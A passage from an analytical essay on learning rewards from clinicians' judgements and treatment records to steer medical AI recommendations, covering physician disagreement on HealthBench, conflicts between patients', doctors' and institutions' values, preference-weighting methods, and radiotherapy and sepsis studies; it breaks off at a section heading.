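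A system that copied physicians' answers would struggle to beat them by that much, but one that learned from how physicians grade answers might. This is the best argument for learning from clinicians' judgements rather than their actions. But OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and the test measures the quality of written answers rather than whether patients get better.

### How far physicians agree

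Physicians' ratings have to be reasonably consistent to serve as the basis for a reward. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time on whether an answer met a criterion, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often.

In an analysis of 60,896 marks by 186 physicians, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Chance could account for much of their agreement on the other 77.5%. Physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases.

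Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the way physicians respond to particular cases, but that share must also include real differences between good and bad answers, because their model has no separate term for the answer. The 2.4% figure suggests that giving better physicians more weight may not remove the disagreement. This may not apply to overrides, since marking an answer doesn't require the practical skill that starting a new drug does.

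Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. They split on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Nearly every case had just two markers, and no physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is settled opinion and how much would change from day to day.

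Other studies have found similar inconsistency. Yesil Science's *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (2026) summarises a study in which 15 clinicians used a shared four-point scale to rate AI-generated health material and some physicians' replies. Pairs of clinicians gave the same score 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, and 59.3% to 79.6% when the researchers merged the points into broader categories. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* reports that in MedHELM, another medical test, a panel of language models scored 0.47 for agreement with clinicians, while clinicians scored 0.43 for agreement with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas think the models' higher figure probably reflects steadier marking, not better judgement. A model that agrees with doctors as closely as they agree with each other can replace a human marker cheaply, but it will reproduce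 the errors doctors share.

### Where rubrics stand in late 2026

By November 2026, the original HealthBench was no longer much use for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that selects and reruns medical tests, tried eight models on it and dropped it because the models' scores were too close together. The project kept HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases and adjusts scores for length so that a model can't gain marks simply by writing more.

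Treatment remains a weak area. On HealthBench Professional, the project's ten highest-ranked models all scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment (median 53.0) than on assessment and diagnosis (median 59.1). The best treatment score was 63.3, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores on safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. Most of the ten did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, and missing information is also what makes physicians disagree. *InclusionMed* adds that clinical use requires separate evidence of benefit to patients.

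A high score means that a model meets the standards of the physicians who wrote the criteria, and those standards can be wrong. Before the trial of small breaths, physicians would probably have awarded points for large ones. After the trial was published, a hospital could have corrected a rubric by changing a line, but a reward inferred from treatment records would have stayed wrong until enough doctors changed their practice.

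## Whose values the reward should express

The argument for steering treatment recommendations by a reward inferred from clinicians depends on the assumption that clinicians' goals are the goals treatment ought to have. Doctors can correct a mistake about what a treatment does once they find it, but that assumption could be false even of clinicians who never made a mistake, because patients and institutions also have a claim on the goals of care.

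### Three claims on one decision

Clinicians have the best claim to judge what a treatment will do. They have trained for years, have seen many similar patients, and owe their patients a professional duty. They are also accountable for the result, which gives them reason both to be careful and to protect themselves.

If a drug prevents strokes but causes bleeding, the patient is the one who would have the stroke or the bleed. Medical training gives a doctor no special authority to decide how bad one is compared with the other, because that is not a medical fact.

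Hospitals, insurers and governments pay for care and have to divide it among patients. An intensive care bed can hold only one patient, and an antibiotic that helps one person slightly makes resistance more likely for everyone. A patient and her doctor are poorly placed to weigh these effects on other people. Institutions also want to protect their own income, but that interest should not influence how doctors treat patients.

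The claims of clinicians, patients and institutions concern different questions, so in principle they are compatible. Clinicians could estimate the effects of each treatment, patients could weigh the effects that fall on them, and institutions could set limits openly. A reward inferred from recorded decisions can't separate these roles, because all three parties influence each decision.

Suppose that family doctors refer 73% of a group of patients to a specialist and treat the rest themselves. Under the noisy-choice rule, the advantage of referring, multiplied by β, is about 1. In an invented case, that total might have these parts:

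| Influence on the decision | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Doctors' view of what is medically better | −0.6 |
| Patients' wish to see a specialist | +0.4 |
| Payment and fear of lawsuits | +1.2 |
| Total | +1.0 |

Suppose doctors think it would be better medicine to treat their patients themselves, but other influences, such as payment, lead them to refer those patients instead. The records reflect only the combined effect of these influences, so a system that maximised the inferred reward would refer everyone. To separate the influences, an analyst would need to see one change while the others stayed the same, for example by comparing similar patients and doctors under different payment contracts.

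### A referral that pays under one contract

*Learning from Disagreement* gives an example of how payment can affect a decision. A 67-year-old has heart failure, and the family doctor could start an SGLT2 inhibitor but refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Under fee-for-service, where insurers pay for each visit or procedure, the referral brings in billable visits, and nobody loses money while the patient waits for the drug. Under a contract that pays the clinic when the patient reaches a health target within the year, starting the drug promptly makes better financial sense.

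Singh and colleagues expect a doctor who sees two such patients in a row to treat them the same way, whatever their insurance contracts. In their account, payment affects treatment slowly, through the organisation. Clinics that earn money from results set up the monitoring and pharmacist support that family doctors need to start the drug, and their doctors get used to starting it. Elsewhere, referral may be the only organised route. If this is right, the influence of payment will look like ordinary medical habit, and doctors may not mention it when asked for their reasons.

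The example is hypothetical, and Singh and colleagues don't measure how much payment changes treatment. There is better evidence that institutional pressure can change treatment. For example, publishing death rates for bypass surgery led hospitals to choose healthier patients. But that pressure was on reputations, not directly on fees, so we can't infer from it how large the effect of a payment contract would be.

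Singh and colleagues' proposed reward takes the contract as an input, alongside the patient's condition and the treatment. This is sensible for describing decisions, since it could help an auditor see how they vary with payment. But if the same reward is used to steer treatment, someone has to choose which contract to enter. If the system enters each patient's own contract, two people with the same illness could get different advice because of their insurance. Singh and colleagues seem to hold two views on this. They define the right action as one that reflects both clinical value and economic context, but they also describe starting the drug in primary care as the correct action for the patient's condition. The second view is easier to defend when the advice is for an individual patient.

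They propose learning from organisations whose contracts pay for results. That would remove the incentive to delay but create others. If a contract pays only when blood pressure falls below a target, the clinic earns nothing for a patient who improves a great deal but just misses the target. Altitude also works under such contracts, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### Strokes and bleeds

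Researchers have measured how far patients and doctors differ on a common decision, how to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. This irregular heartbeat allows clots to form in the heart and cause strokes. Warfarin, an anticoagulant, prevents many of these strokes but makes bleeding more likely. Aspirin is a weaker alternative.

*Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues, 2001) reports interviews with 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. The interviewers asked how many strokes a drug would have to prevent to be worth taking, and how many extra bleeds would be acceptable. The table gives the average answers per 100 patients over two years.

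| Threshold | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes prevented to justify warfarin | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Fewest strokes prevented to justify aspirin | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 14.7 | 6.7 |

All the differences between patients and physicians were statistically significant except the one for strokes and aspirin. The average patient in this study would accept warfarin if it caused 14 extra bleeds, but the average physician would not. A system following a reward that perfectly captured these physicians' aims would therefore withhold a drug that many of the patients wanted.

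Later research makes the gap less certain. The protocol for a repeat study, *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, warned that the two groups might have differed only because they understood the options differently. In *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Alonso-Coello, Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2015) then interviewed 96 patients and 96 physicians. They asked how many extra bleeds participants would accept from warfarin instead of aspirin to prevent three strokes in 100 patients over two years. The median answer was 10 in both groups.

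Individual answers varied widely around the 2001 averages, from 0 to 100 among patients and from 0 to 50 among physicians. One cluster of patients would accept more than 35 bleeds, but there was no similar cluster of physicians. A reward that matched the median physician would also match the median patient, but it would still be badly wrong for many people.

*Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) again found a gap between the groups. In the study, 152 patients and 164 physicians made a series of choices between treatments with different risks. Patients' choices implied that a disabling stroke was 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, while physicians' choices implied that the two were equally important. Employees of Bayer and Janssen, which sell an anticoagulant, helped to write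 the paper, and a finding that patients give more weight to strokes than doctors do supports wider use of such drugs.

By contrast, *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review, reports that fewer patients would take anticoagulants if treatment followed their own preferences than if it followed guidelines. Adding the same extra weight on strokes for every patient would therefore not correct a reward inferred from doctors.

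Differences like these can decide whether treatment is worthwhile at all. *The threshold model revisited* works this out for people who have had a clot in a vein and may have another. In its example, an anticoagulant lowers the risk of a new clot by 81.2% and carries a 4.8% risk of bleeding. If v is how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the patient's risk of another clot is above

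threshold = v × 4.8% / 0.812

Most patients think a bleed is about three quarters as bad as a clot, so v is 0.75 and the threshold is 4.4%. For a patient who considers them equally bad, the threshold is 5.9%, and for one who thinks a clot is 22 times as bad as a bleed, it is 0.3%. If patients with each of these views all have a 2% risk of another clot, only the last should take the drug, although their medical situations are identical.

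### What averaging does

One response to such differences is to average people's weights into a single reward. Suppose drug A prevents three more strokes per 100 patients than drug B but causes 12 more bleeds. Half the patients worry mainly about bleeding and half about strokes.

| Patients | Bleeds that are as bad as one stroke | Three strokes prevented are worth | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
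| Worried about bleeding | 2 | 6 bleeds | B |
| Worried about strokes | 12 | 36 bleeds | A |
| Average of the two | 7 | 21 bleeds | A |

The averaged reward recommends drug A to everyone, including patients who are worried about bleeding. By those patients' own values, the drug's extra harm is twice its extra benefit, and they would have turned it down.

Averaging can even go against the majority. If two thirds of the patients are worried about bleeding, the average falls to 5.3 bleeds per stroke, so preventing three strokes is worth 16 bleeds. That is still more than 12, so the system recommends drug A although most patients would choose drug B, because the minority's preference is strong enough to outweigh theirs.

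This may be reasonable when a single decision has to serve everyone, such as which of two drugs to stock in an ambulance with room for only one. The minority's large gain then compensates for the majority's smaller loss. A doctor who can prescribe either drug doesn't need to make that trade.

### If clinicians already follow patients' wishes

One possible defense of inferred rewards is that good doctors ask patients what they want, so their decisions already express patients' values. The study of antidepressants for bipolar disorder similarly treated clinicians' choices as a noisy stand-in for patients' preferences.

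Suppose doctors always follow their patients' wishes, as the defence claims. Of 100 similar patients, 70 want drug A and 30 want drug B, and each gets the drug they want. The charts don't record these wishes, so an analyst sees only that 70% received drug A. The inferred reward therefore favours drug A, and a system that maximises it recommends drug A to all 100, including the 30 who want drug B. Assigning the drugs at random in the doctors' proportions would be worse, giving an average of 58 patients the drug they want (49 who want drug A and 9 who want drug B). The more closely doctors follow their patients' wishes, the more is lost by replacing their choices with the system's recommendations.

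Recording patients' wishes would solve part of the problem, because the reward could then depend on them. It would also show how often doctors follow them. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist McDougall cites research that few health care providers consistently try to involve patients in decisions, and that fewer still adjust care to patients' preferences. Guessing patients' wishes would not be a good substitute for asking, because Alonso-Coello and colleagues conclude that a doctor's values will often differ from an individual patient's, even though the medians for the two groups in their study were the same.

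Doctors who know what a patient wants can still disagree about what to do. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 written dilemmas. Each offered two medically reasonable options and stated what the patient, or someone speaking for the patient, had asked for. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The researchers selected cases in which important values conflict, so patients' wishes probably settle a larger share of everyday medical decisions. In hard cases, though, the doctor's own priorities still affect the decision even when the patient's wishes are known.

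### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

Ethicists have argued about whose values a medical program should use since at least 2019, mostly in discussing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* objects that Watson ranked treatments by how long patients survived free of disease, whatever the individual patient cared about. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid more chemotherapy saw a list ordered by someone else's priorities. McDougall warns that such fixed, hidden values could bring back the paternalism of "doctor knows best", with a computer in the doctor's place. Patients could still reject the top treatment, but they would be reacting to a ranking that their values should have shaped. McDougall calls for "value-flexible" systems, which rank treatments by each patient's own goals.

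This criticism applies even more strongly to an inferred reward. Anyone can state and dispute Watson's goal of longer survival, but the trade-offs in an inferred reward come from thousands of decisions by many doctors, perhaps none of whom hold exactly those values.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci objects to McDougall that Watson is machine learning and not AI, but that distinction has little bearing on whose values Watson uses. He also argues that programs with large amounts of data are particularly well placed to take account of individual differences, and definitely better placed than overworked oncologists. That may be true, but hospital data often omit what patients want, and more computing power won't supply it. Di Nucci himself accepts that a system ought to consider patients' wishes.

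Di Nucci's third objection is more persuasive. He distinguishes advice from decisions and argues that Watson only gives evidence to a doctor, who then decides with the patient. He also worries that adding the patient's values to the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. An estimate of a treatment's effects is useful when nobody's preferences have altered it, because patients can then apply their own.

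Ranking treatments, however, takes more than estimating their effects. If one treatment prevents more strokes and another causes fewer bleeds, a program needs a weight for each outcome to rank them. Similarly, a program that reports a 15% chance of cancer leaves the patient to decide whether to have a biopsy, but one that recommends a biopsy whenever the chance is above 10% treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not she agrees. Di Nucci's distinction therefore supports programs that report the likely effects of each option and counts against ranking the options by an inferred reward. Advice can also influence decisions without replacing them, as the AI Clinician's suggestions did when they changed the doses that doctors prescribed.

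McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answered that such systems create opportunities for shared decision-making as well as risks. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to test who is right. Researchers who study decision aids, such as leaflets that explain a patient's options, already measure "value-congruence", or how well a patient's eventual treatment fits what matters to them. They could compare value-congruence between patients who see a ranked list of treatments and patients who see only the treatments' likely effects. They would have to ask patients about their values first, since seeing a ranking might change what patients say they care about.

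### The values of medical language models

Many people now ask language models medical questions, and these models' priorities are harder to identify than Watson's. Chandak and colleagues also gave their 50 dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each, and told the models to answer as an experienced physician. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Its answers rarely varied, and the variation was unrelated to how divided the physicians were.

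To estimate the priorities behind these choices, the researchers used four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting for the patient's good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and fairness (justice). They labelled each option +1 if it promotes a principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. They then fitted a weight for each principle:

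log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the principles of weight × (label of option 1 − label of option 2)

In effect, this infers a small reward function from choices. As a group, the physicians gave more weight to autonomy than to justice or avoiding harm. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range seen among individual physicians.

The estimates depend on the labels, which are open to dispute. When eight physicians labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, they agreed with one another 59% of the time and with the originals 70% of the time. Fifty answers are also few for judging one person's priorities, and the method could distinguish the priorities of only 11 of the 25 physicians from equal weights.

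Even a model with ordinary priorities could do harm that an ordinary doctor could not. People who see different doctors encounter different priorities, and a patient who disagrees with one doctor can look for another. If millions of people consult the same model, they all encounter the same priorities, a risk that Chandak and colleagues call amplification.

Telling the model what the patient values should help, but perhaps less than its answers suggest. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four families of models and found that they always acknowledged patients' stated values but did not change their recommendations in proportion. When the researchers made the models list the patient's values before reasoning, the recommendations became less sensitive to those values. It is hard to say how much the recommendations should have changed, but acknowledging a patient's wishes is clearly poor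 evidence that those wishes affected the advice.

*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to publish a label with each medical AI tool, based on how the tool handles a library of cases in which values conflict. A label might show that a tool usually agrees with most insurers and disagrees with most patients. That would help a hospital choose between tools, although, according to the article, individual patients may differ from the majority of any group.

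### Asking patients for their weights

Statisticians have developed a way to put each patient's own weights into the reward. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating patient preferences into estimation of optimal individualized treatment rules*, start from the observation that no single composite outcome may suit everyone when patients' preferences differ. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, a lecture that explains the method, add that patients can't be expected to choose numerical weights without training. Butler and colleagues therefore use a questionnaire, in four steps:

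1. Estimate how each treatment affects two outcomes, Y and Z, for each kind of patient.
2. Ask patients a set of yes-or-no questions, and use the pattern of answers to estimate a hidden preference, h, for each patient.
3. Turn h into a weight between 0 and 1, written Φ(h), which is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below h.
4. Recommend the treatment with the highest value of Φ(h) × expected Y + (1 − Φ(h)) × expected Z.

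A patient with h = 0 has a weight of 0.5 and cares equally about Y and Z. A patient with h = 1 has a weight of 0.84 and cares roughly 5.3 times as much about Y as about Z.

Butler and colleagues tried the method on a trial that randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to one of several newer antipsychotics or to perphenazine, an older one. The two outcomes were symptoms and side effects. The researchers also used patients' answers to nine of ten questions about their attitudes to medication. Rules based only on symptoms tended to favour the newer drugs, while those based only on side effects tended to favour perphenazine. The rule that used patients' preferences fell in between.

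This reward takes the drugs' effects from the trial and the values from patients, without using clinicians' treatment choices. Because the trial assigned drugs at random, its estimates are less open to confounding than estimates from hospital records. The researchers prove that, with enough patients and questions, their rule does as well as one that knows every patient's true preference.

The method's weakest point is the proof's assumption that the model linking answers to preferences is correct. The answers can show that one patient is more favourable to medication than another, but not that h = 0 means caring equally about symptoms and side effects. The formula in step 3 imposes that meaning. A negative attitude to medication may also come from a false belief about what the drugs do, so patients' errors can be mistaken for values, just as clinicians' can. Asking directly how many bleeds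 are as bad as a stroke, as Devereaux and colleagues did in effect, would set the scale, but it relies on patients understanding the numbers.

Preferences can also change during a long illness. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods that extend the approach to a series of decisions. One of them trades quality of life against length of survival.

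### Mixing community and physician views

Templin and colleagues' method, PiPrO, combines the views of the community and physicians. A language model converts a description of a case for each group into a list of numbers, and a second program turns each list into a score. A single weight, alpha, sets how much each score counts towards a prediction. The program learns alpha from feedback and uses the same value for everyone.

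In simulations, alpha moved towards the physicians when the community's feedback was noisier, and towards the community when the physicians' feedback was more biased. This is a good way to combine two measurements of the same thing, such as a patient's risk of a stroke, but a poor way to combine two sets of values, because a group whose members disagree will look noisy even if each of them is consistent. In the example of drugs A and B, patients' answers would be split between 2 and 12 bleeds per stroke. A method that treated this split as noise would give patients less influence because they differ from one another, even though their differences are the reason to ask them individually.

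Using a single weight for everyone also has the same problem as averaging, no matter which groups supply the scores. The feedback in the study was simulated, and Templin and colleagues call for tests with real communities. Their approach seems better suited to decisions a community has to make together, such as how far to limit antibiotics to slow resistance, than to an individual's choice of treatment.

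### Offering every option that someone could reasonably want

A system can also avoid choosing weights and show each treatment that is best under some reasonable weighting. In an invented example, four treatments have these scores, where higher is better:

| Treatment | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects | Best when the weight on relief is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | Above 0.57 |
| B | 6 | 6 | Between 0.43 and 0.57 |
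| C | 2 | 9 | Below 0.43 |
| D | 3 | 7.5 | Never |

The system would offer A, B and C, and explain what each is good for. Butler and colleagues make this kind of list possible by estimating the best rule for every weighting at once, before asking patients anything.

Treatment D shows the risk of relying on weighted sums. No other treatment beats it on both measures, and a patient who needs a relief score of at least 3 to keep working and otherwise wants as few side effects as possible would choose it. Butler and colleagues prove that some weighting will reproduce any rational patient's choice between two treatments, but their proof doesn't cover choices among more than two. For those choices, a safer list would include every treatment that no other treatment beats on every measure.

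Templin and colleagues describe a related technique that offers several treatments with nearly equal totals under a single reward, which leaves room to choose on cost or convenience. But as they point out, it excludes any treatment that scores clearly worse on that reward. If the reward measures only survival, a patient who would accept a shorter life for more comfort won't be offered that option.

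Under this approach, institutions can remove options that cost too much, as long as they tell patients what they have removed and why. Clinicians alone should not decide which weightings count as reasonable. In Alonso-Coello and colleagues' interviews, no physician would accept more than 50 extra bleeds to prevent three strokes. A list of options based on the physicians' range would leave out a drug that prevented three strokes and caused 60 extra bleeds, although at least one patient interviewed would have taken it.

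## Limited roles for an inferred reward in real recommendations

A hospital that doubts whether an inferred reward should choose treatments can still use it in a smaller role. The reward could flag unusual decisions for review, restrict a system to treatments that clinicians already use, break ties between treatments with similar outcomes, or supply a starting estimate for later evidence to revise. A hospital that gives the reward more authority has to accept more of the argument for letting it steer treatment.

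### Flagging decisions for review

The least demanding role for an inferred reward is to flag low-scoring decisions for a colleague to review. A reward can be useful for this even if using it to choose treatments could do harm. Suppose that 50 of a ward's 1,000 decisions are mistakes, and that the reward flags 30 of them along with 70 sound decisions. Reviewers who check the 100 flagged decisions will find 30 mistakes, whereas 100 decisions picked at random would include about 5. But a system that replaced all the flagged treatments would correct at most 30 mistakes and might spoil 70 sound decisions.

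Flagging assumes only that unusual decisions are wrong more often than usual ones. This is weaker than assuming the reward is free of clinicians' mistakes. Flagging also doesn't require clinicians to have the right aims, because a reviewer judges each case. Like consensus pruning, it fails when most clinicians make the same mistake, because the few who avoid it then have to explain their decisions to colleagues, who may talk them out of the right choice.

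Researchers have tried a similar check on radiotherapy in clinical trials, where poor treatment plans can distort the result. *Implementation of Machine Learning Models to Ensure Radiotherapy Quality* describes models trained on 50 patients' plans from a multicentre lung cancer trial. The researchers compared the models' plans for 80 other patients with the submitted plans. These models learn from good plans without inferring a reward, but an expert can use them in the same way, to decide which plans need a second look.

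### Keeping to common treatments

A hospital could also let a system choose based on patients' outcomes, but only among treatments that clinicians give fairly often, as the AI Clinician did. This assumes that rare treatments are rarely the best ones. It doesn't need an inferred reward, since counting recorded treatments is enough to identify the common ones.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* builds recommendations this way. It fits a decision tree, which uses a series of simple questions to sort patients into groups with similar treatment patterns. Suppose clinicians give treatment A to 50% of a group, B to 30%, C to 15% and D to 5%. The simplest policy recommends A to the whole group. A looser policy offers the two most common treatments and lets the clinician choose, with their rescaled frequencies (62.5% and 37.5%) as a guide. Another version recommends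 whichever of the two had the better average outcome. This version could recommend B but never C or D, however well patients given those treatments did.

The researchers tested these policies on 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, and 11,482 with sepsis. People with arthritis usually stay on the same drug between visits, so one tree predicts whether a patient will switch and another predicts the new drug. The arthritis score is 10 minus an index of disease activity, and the sepsis score is 100 for survival and −100 for death, so higher is better for both.

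| Policy | Arthritis score | Effective sample | Sepsis score | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning methods | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

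The effective sample is roughly the number of patients an estimate is based on, and it shrinks as a policy moves away from what clinicians do. Random treatment had the best sepsis score, equivalent to a death rate of about 1%, but from an effective sample of fewer than two patients. The researchers therefore stay close to existing practice, arguing that a policy has limited practical value if nobody can evaluate it.

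For arthritis, recommending the most common treatment lowered estimated disease activity by 1.8 points compared with current practice, and the gap was fairly consistent across 50 random splits of the data. For sepsis, the scores correspond to a fall in deaths from about 14% to 13%, but the middle half of the estimated scores ran from 66.8 to 82.9, a range that includes the score for current practice.

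The arthritis result may also make the policy look better than it is. Patients tend to stay on a drug that works, so those whose records match a policy of not switching drugs may be the ones who were responding well. The trees account for recorded disease activity, but the researchers acknowledge that factors missing from the data could still bias the estimates.

Limiting recommendations to common treatments fails when common practice is wrong. In the 1990s, this limit would have excluded small ventilator breaths for patients with injured lungs. A hospital that uses such a limit therefore needs a way to add treatments supported by good trial evidence.

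### Breaking ties

Suppose a system estimates that two treatments lead to death in 13.0% and 13.2% of patients, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. An inferred reward could then be used to choose the treatment that better fits clinicians' apparent aims. This is a good idea only if the reward is right about whatever distinguishes the two treatments and clinicians' aims are the right guide to it. It matters less whether pursuing those aims more consistently improves care, because the choice can do only limited harm if the outcomes really are close.

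If an inferred reward is used only to break ties between treatments, how limited its role is depends on what counts as a tie. A system that treats any difference in mortality below one percentage point as a tie, and always picks the worse treatment, could cause up to 100 extra deaths among 10,000 patients.

Two treatments can also look tied because there is too little evidence to separate them. Following clinicians is then a reasonable default, since they may know something the data don't show. But if survival really is the same, the treatments probably differ in side effects, convenience or cost. Patients who can take part in the decision should weigh these differences themselves, so it is better to show them the options than to break the tie with the inferred reward. The inferred reward is more useful when a patient is unconscious and has left no relevant wishes.

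### Providing a starting estimate

When a hospital has little other evidence, it could start from the inferred reward and revise it as outcomes and patients' answers come in. The reward then only has to be a reasonable first guess at what treatment should aim for, and better than the available alternatives. The danger is that later evidence may not change it enough.

Suppose clinicians' choices imply that a drug raises survival by 10 percentage points, and a trial of 400 patients finds a gain of 2. A simple way to combine the two is

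revised gain = (n × 10 + 400 × 2) / (n + 400)

where n is the number of trial patients that the clinicians' belief is worth. If n is 100, the revised gain is 3.6 points. If the hospital sets n at 10,000 because it has 10,000 charts, the revised gain is 9.7 points, and the trial has hardly mattered. That would be a mistake, because the charts are evidence of what clinicians believe about the drug, and 10,000 repetitions of one false belief don't make it more likely to be true.

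If a patient says how many bleeds would be as bad as a stroke, that answer should replace the clinicians' figure rather than be averaged with it, because the clinicians' figure was only a guess at what this patient wants.

As with overrides, a system that always recommends the treatment with the higher starting estimate can prevent the collection of evidence that would correct its estimates.

### Where imitation has reached the clinic

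Using an inferred reward to choose the treatment outright works only if all four premises are true. The closest working examples come from radiotherapy, where programs learn from past treatment plans. A plan sets out how beams will deliver the prescribed dose to a tumour while sparing the organs around it.

McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues tested such a program on 100 men with prostate cancer at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, part of the University Health Network (UHN). According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it?* (2021), the program finds the most similar patients among 99 whose plans had passed peer review and bases a new plan on theirs. Oncologists compared its plans with human ones without knowing which was which. They found 89% of the program's plans acceptable and preferred them to the human plans 72% of the time.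 Planning with the program took 47 hours instead of 118.

The program's plans won 83% of comparisons for patients who had already been treated, but only 61% when the chosen plan would be used on the patient. UHN presents this as a question of trust, but simple distrust of machines can't easily explain it, because the oncologists didn't know which plans came from the program. They may have looked harder at details, or preferred familiar-looking plans, when their choice would affect a patient's care. The two groups were also made up of different patients. Whatever the reason, judgements about past cases didn't fully predict judgements in the clinic, which matters for any reward built from clinicians' ratings. The centre later adopted the program for most of its prostate patients. Two of the researchers receive royalties from a company that sells radiotherapy planning software.

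A later study at the same centre had a more modest result. Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, tested a program on 61 children and adults with brain tumours. The program had been trained on 95 high-quality plans. Oncologists accepted 54 of the 58 machine plans they rated and 103 of the 110 human ones. They chose the machine plan for 36% of patients, about the share expected by chance, since most patients had one machine plan and two human ones. The machine plans took 46 minutes less to make and slightly reduced the average dose to healthy brain. The study couldn't show whether that reduction helps patients.

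Several features make imitation safer here than in intensive care:

- **Selected examples.** The programs learn from plans that experts have judged to be good, not from everything that a hospital did.
- **A goal set in advance.** In the brain tumour study, doctors had already outlined the tumour and prescribed the dose, so the program didn't have to infer how to trade one aim against another.
- **Checks before treatment.** Software calculates the dose to each organ, staff deliver the plan to a test object called a phantom, and an oncologist approves it. In sepsis, doctors see the effects of a dose only after giving it.
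- **Known limits.** Tsang and colleagues excluded tumours that extended outside the skull because the program had no examples of them and couldn't plan for them acceptably.

A bad plan also doesn't lead directly to another decision by the program, so errors are less likely to build up than in behavioural cloning over a long hospital stay. These safeguards would still miss a mistaken dose limit that all the planners and reviewers accepted.

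### What intensive-care clinicians do with advice

Even a good policy can help patients only if clinicians use its advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from a hospital database. The clinicians saw recommendations from the AI Clinician for three of the patients. The researchers looked for cases where its advice differed from common practice.

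Seven clinicians ignored the advice. Twelve adapted it, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or waiting first to see whether fluid worked. Three either followed each recommendation completely or rejected it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

Clinicians who saw the advice chose the recommended treatment 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who didn't see it. Their agreement with the choice that most senior doctors had made without advice fell from 63% to 50%. Of the 36 advised decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only 6 fully matched the AI Clinician's. The study was too small to establish these effects, but the results suggest that advice can lead to treatment that follows neither the system nor ordinary practice. Estimates of how patients would do under the system's policy don't cover such treatment.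 Clinicians' changes to the recommendations could still be useful data, since *Learning from Disagreement* argues that a modified recommendation reveals more about a clinician's preferences than an acceptance or rejection.

Many clinicians had good reasons not to follow the system exactly. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a check of how the patient responds to having their legs raised, neither of which the system had access to. One clinician compared its recommendation of 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to sprinkling water on the patient.

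The study also suggests that descriptive use can turn into steering. One display showed how often clinicians had given each treatment to similar patients. A clinician who had planned to restart a vasopressor switched to fluids, partly because few others had restarted it. Other clinicians worried that the display would teach novices to copy common errors. One of them was "highly suspect of what other people do", but suggested that the system could learn to copy that clinician's own decisions.

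### Scoring a policy by its own reward

A developer who tries to show that steering works by calculating the new policy's reward is scoring the policy by what it was designed to maximise. The improvement figures in the study of antidepressants for bipolar disorder have the same flaw.

Suppose clinicians give treatment A to 73% of similar patients and treatment B to the rest, and an inferred reward assigns 1 point to A and 0 to B. Current practice scores 0.73 on average and always giving A scores 1, an apparent improvement of 37%. But if 80% of patients survive with A and 90% with B, always giving A lowers survival from 82.7% to 80%.

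Testing the policy on new patients doesn't solve this problem if the developer scores the results with the same reward. Bovenzi and colleagues had the same problem when they used a reward learned from the consensus to suggest that correcting unusual treatment generally benefits patients. A fair test needs a measure that wasn't used to train the policy and that matters to patients in its own right.

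### A trial that would test steering

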